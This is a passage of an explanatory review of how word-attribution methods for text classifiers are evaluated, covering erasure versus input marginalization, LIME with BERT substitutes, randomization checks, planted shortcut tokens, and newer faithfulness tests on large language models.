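Pham and colleagues ran this test on SST-2. They scored the words in every sentence, deleted the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30%, and trained five classifiers for each setting. They then repeated the experiment, replacing those words with BERT's substitutes instead of deleting them. Classifiers trained on the unedited sentences were 92.6% accurate.

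| Edit used in the test | Share of words edited | Deletion ranking | Input marginalization ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 10% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| Deletion | 20% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Deletion | 30% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |
| Substitution | 10% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| Substitution | 20% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 88.2% |
| Substitution | 30% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 85.2% |

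Both methods found far more informative words than a random ranking did. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only in the top row, where deletion did better (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence for deletion, because six independent comparisons have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no real difference.

In the other five rows, substitution could have a small advantage that this experiment missed, but probably not a large one. The five classifiers in a group typically varied by about one percentage point, so a difference of less than about 1.5 points would usually not be statistically significant.

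Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new classifier can learn to use words that the original ignored. Suppose the original relied on "superb" and ignored "moving", and a ranking correctly puts "superb" first. Removing "superb" may hardly affect the new classifier, because it can learn the label from "moving" instead. The test would then penalise a correct ranking. The test measures how much information the removed words carried, which is only indirect evidence of what the original classifier used.

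### Human highlights and random weights

Pham and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had marked as important. For each method, they highlighted the words that scored above a threshold, using the threshold that worked best for that method. In the table, precision is the share of the highlighted words that people had also marked, and recall is the share of the words people marked that were also highlighted. Each cell gives the result for input marginalization first and deletion second.

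| Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.61 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by at least two people | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by three people | 0.38 / 0.47 | 0.57 / 0.59 |
| MultiRC | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.06 / 0.29 |

Input marginalization beat deletion only on precision for film reviews. It fell furthest behind on recall for MultiRC, a set of questions about passages of roughly 300 tokens. The problem with predictable words, which is worse in long texts, could explain this. But people had marked whole sentences in MultiRC, so a method that picked out only the decisive words in those sentences would also have low recall. Input marginalization highlighted 6% of the tokens, deletion 27% and people 16%.

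A classifier that predicts people's labels well may not rely on the words people consider important, although Pham and colleagues reason that it should. Bastings and colleagues cite research on classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, which learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". A faithful explanation would highlight the rating, even if people had marked the reviewer's opinions. Agreement with people is therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

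Another test, from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), checks whether scores depend on the classifier at all. The experimenter replaces some of the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and scores the words again. If the scores hardly change, they can't be describing what the classifier learned. Pham and colleagues randomised the last layer of three classifiers for each task:

| Change after randomising | Input marginalization | Deletion |
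|---|---|---|
| SST-2, share of scores that changed sign | 62.3% | 71.4% |
| e-SNLI, share of scores that changed sign | 49.6% | 56.1% |
| SST-2, average change in size | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| e-SNLI, average change in size | 0.16 | 0.26 |

They take the smaller changes as evidence that input marginalization is less sensitive to the classifier. The sign changes are hard to interpret. If the old and new scores were unrelated, and positive and negative scores were equally common, about half of the signs would change. A rate of 71% is therefore not clearly better than 62%. The changes in size are more informative, but input marginalization's scores on film reviews were already smaller (0.17 on average, against 0.22 for deletion), so they had less room to change. The best evidence of insensitivity is that predictable words such as "stepping" scored near zero with every set of random weights.

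### Why realistic substitutes didn't help

Pham and colleagues give two explanations for these results. One is that deleting a single word does little damage, so a natural substitute has little to repair. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Replacing it lowered accuracy by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points, respectively.

However, accuracy can miss the damage because it changes only when the predicted label does. In Kim and colleagues' example, replacing a comma with the padding symbol gave the comma a high score without changing the label. Pham and colleagues' tests also don't compare scores across training runs, so they don't address Hase and colleagues' objection that erasure scores depend partly on the random seed.

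The other explanation is that input marginalization gives low scores to predictable words. If this is the main cause, the results are evidence against averaging over replacements that include the original word, not against every kind of substitution. Pham and colleagues argued against leaving the original word out but didn't test doing so. They also didn't test contrasts chosen in advance, such as replacing "great" with "terrible".

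### When half of the words change

Realistic substitutes should help more when an edit removes many words. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes such edits. To explain one prediction, it:

1. creates many versions of the text, each with a random set of words missing;
2. runs the classifier on every version;
3. fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to versions that are close to the original;
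4. uses the numbers in the formula as the words' scores.

The formula is

predicted output = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, b is a constant, and wᵢ is the score of word i. Since LIME removes words at random, wᵢ is roughly the average output with the word minus the average output without it.

LIME typically deletes about half of the words, often leaving the text badly broken. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, such edits lowered accuracy by 16.4 points on film reviews, 25.7 on e-SNLI and 17.9 on MultiRC. They therefore modified LIME to fill each gap with BERT's most likely word, and tested the original and the modified LIME with 1,000 edited texts per sentence.

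The substitutes improved LIME in all nine retraining comparisons on SST-2. These covered three shares of words, each edited in three ways: deletion, BERT's substitutes, and substitutes from a BERT further trained on film reviews. When the researchers deleted the top 10% of words, the new classifiers' accuracy was 74.0% if LIME had used substitutes and 75.5% if it hadn't. At 30%, it was 70.8% and 77.5%. In one comparison, the difference was only 0.1 points. The substitutes also helped when the test deleted words, so the improvement can't come entirely from the method and the test editing words the same way.

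The substitutes didn't bring LIME closer to human judgement. A combined measure of precision and recall fell slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557, and using the BERT trained on film reviews made almost no difference.

Substitutes improved LIME but didn't make it clearly better than deleting one word at a time. In the six retraining comparisons that used the same edits as the earlier single-word experiment, LIME with substitutes did better in three and deletion did better in three. LIME also ran the classifier about 1,000 times per sentence, far more than deletion needs.

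### Planting words that decide the label

A fairer test would use a classifier whose important words are already known. Bastings and colleagues create one by planting a shortcut in the training data. They:

1. choose new tokens that never occur in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1";
2. insert them into copies of real examples and change the labels to match, so that "#0" always means negative and "#1" always means positive;
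3. train a classifier on the original data plus these copies, which make the dataset 20% larger;
4. check that the classifier has learned the shortcut;
5. count how often an explanation method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

The check in step 4 uses new texts that all contain the shortcut. A classifier trained with the shortcut should be right almost every time, and one trained only on the original data should do no better than chance. Every classifier trained with a planted shortcut was at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. These results show that the planted tokens decide the label.

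Harder shortcuts used two tokens. In one, "#0" and "#1" determined the label only when a third token was also present. In another, "#0" and "#1" were both present and their order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues tested these shortcuts on SST-2, on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, and on comments labelled for toxicity.

No method was best for every classifier. One simple method measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. For BERT, it ranked the planted tokens at the top at least 99% of the time in seven of the nine tests, and 87% of the time in the worst test. For an older recurrent network, it did so only about 50% of the time in six of the nine.

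In their experiments with LIME, Bastings and colleagues either deleted words or filled the gaps with [UNK] or [MASK]. Deletion gave the worst results on average. [UNK] often did better than [MASK], possibly because BERT had seen [UNK] but not [MASK] while training for the task. Pham and colleagues also found that the way LIME fills the gaps matters. However, Bastings and colleagues didn't try real-word substitutes or score words by deleting them one at a time.

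If the test is extended to substitution, the choice of planted words matters. BERT would never predict an invented token such as "#0", so the original word would have almost no weight in the average, and the test wouldn't expose input marginalization's main weakness. Planting ordinary words would be more informative, especially if some were easy to predict and others weren't. Bastings and colleagues note that existing words can serve as shortcuts if the data contain no counterexamples. For instance, "not" could signal a negative label if no positive review contained it.

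Deletion has a different weakness in this test. If "#0" appears in a review that is already negative, deleting it may leave the prediction unchanged, so the token scores near zero even though it decides the label in other reviews. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets where the planted tokens always contradicted the review's original label, and got very similar results for the methods they tested.

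A planted shortcut is also simpler than most of what a classifier learns. A method that finds "#0" may still fail when the evidence is spread over a whole paragraph. The published results come from a single training run of each classifier, so they don't show how much the methods' rankings would vary between runs.

### Tests on newer models

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned all their classifiers from the same small BERT model, and two of their three datasets had texts of about 20 to 24 tokens, so their results may not hold for large language models. Evaluations of newer models still mostly rely on removal. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero in models including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and then tries keeping only those tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses areas under perturbation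 curves for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses deletion as one of its four tests of explanation methods.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another flaw in the two measures that Zhao and Shan had used for ReAGent. These measures derive from *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), which proposed removing words partially, according to their scores, so that a test could distinguish methods that choose the same top words but score them differently. In Huang and Chan's implementation, a word's score is the probability that the test keeps the word instead of setting its embedding to zero. The test therefore keeps more of the text when a method gives every word a high score, and this alone preserves the prediction.

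The effect was large on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the measure that rewards preserving the prediction, a better result than any of six established methods. Those methods kept between 8 and 21 words and got between 0.032 and 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.41 without changing their order. Huang and Chan then compare the methods at many shares.

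With this correction, ReAGent's substitution-based scores beat random scores on preserving the prediction in both models (0.459 against 0.427 in one, and 0.419 against 0.365 in the other). On the measure based on removing important words, they were about level with random scores (0.761 against 0.779, and 0.502 against 0.499). The two models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. To save computation, Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 rounds per run, although Zhao and Shan's runs averaged at least 108, so the comparison may understate ReAGent's performance. The test still sets embeddings to zero, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text.

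Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, adapted the idea of known evidence to models too large to retrain. They built 2,000 prompts, each containing part of a story, a science passage and a question about the science. A good method should give high scores to the words in the passage that support the answer and low scores to the story. Their measure is the supporting words' share of the total score minus the story's share.

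ReAGent came second to the evaluating paper's own method on this test in all four models, which ranged from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-70B. Its results were between 3.35 and 3.78. But the scores for a prompt are supposed to add up to 1, so the measure can't exceed 1 if they are all positive. The published figures must come from a different calculation, so the ranking is provisional until someone repeats the test.

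It is also less certain which words are important to the model than it is with planted words. One question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A large model can probably answer "the leaves" without the passage, so the passage may have little effect on its answer. A method that accurately showed this small effect would get a low score. An experimenter could avoid the problem by first asking each question without the passage and keeping only those that the model gets wrong.
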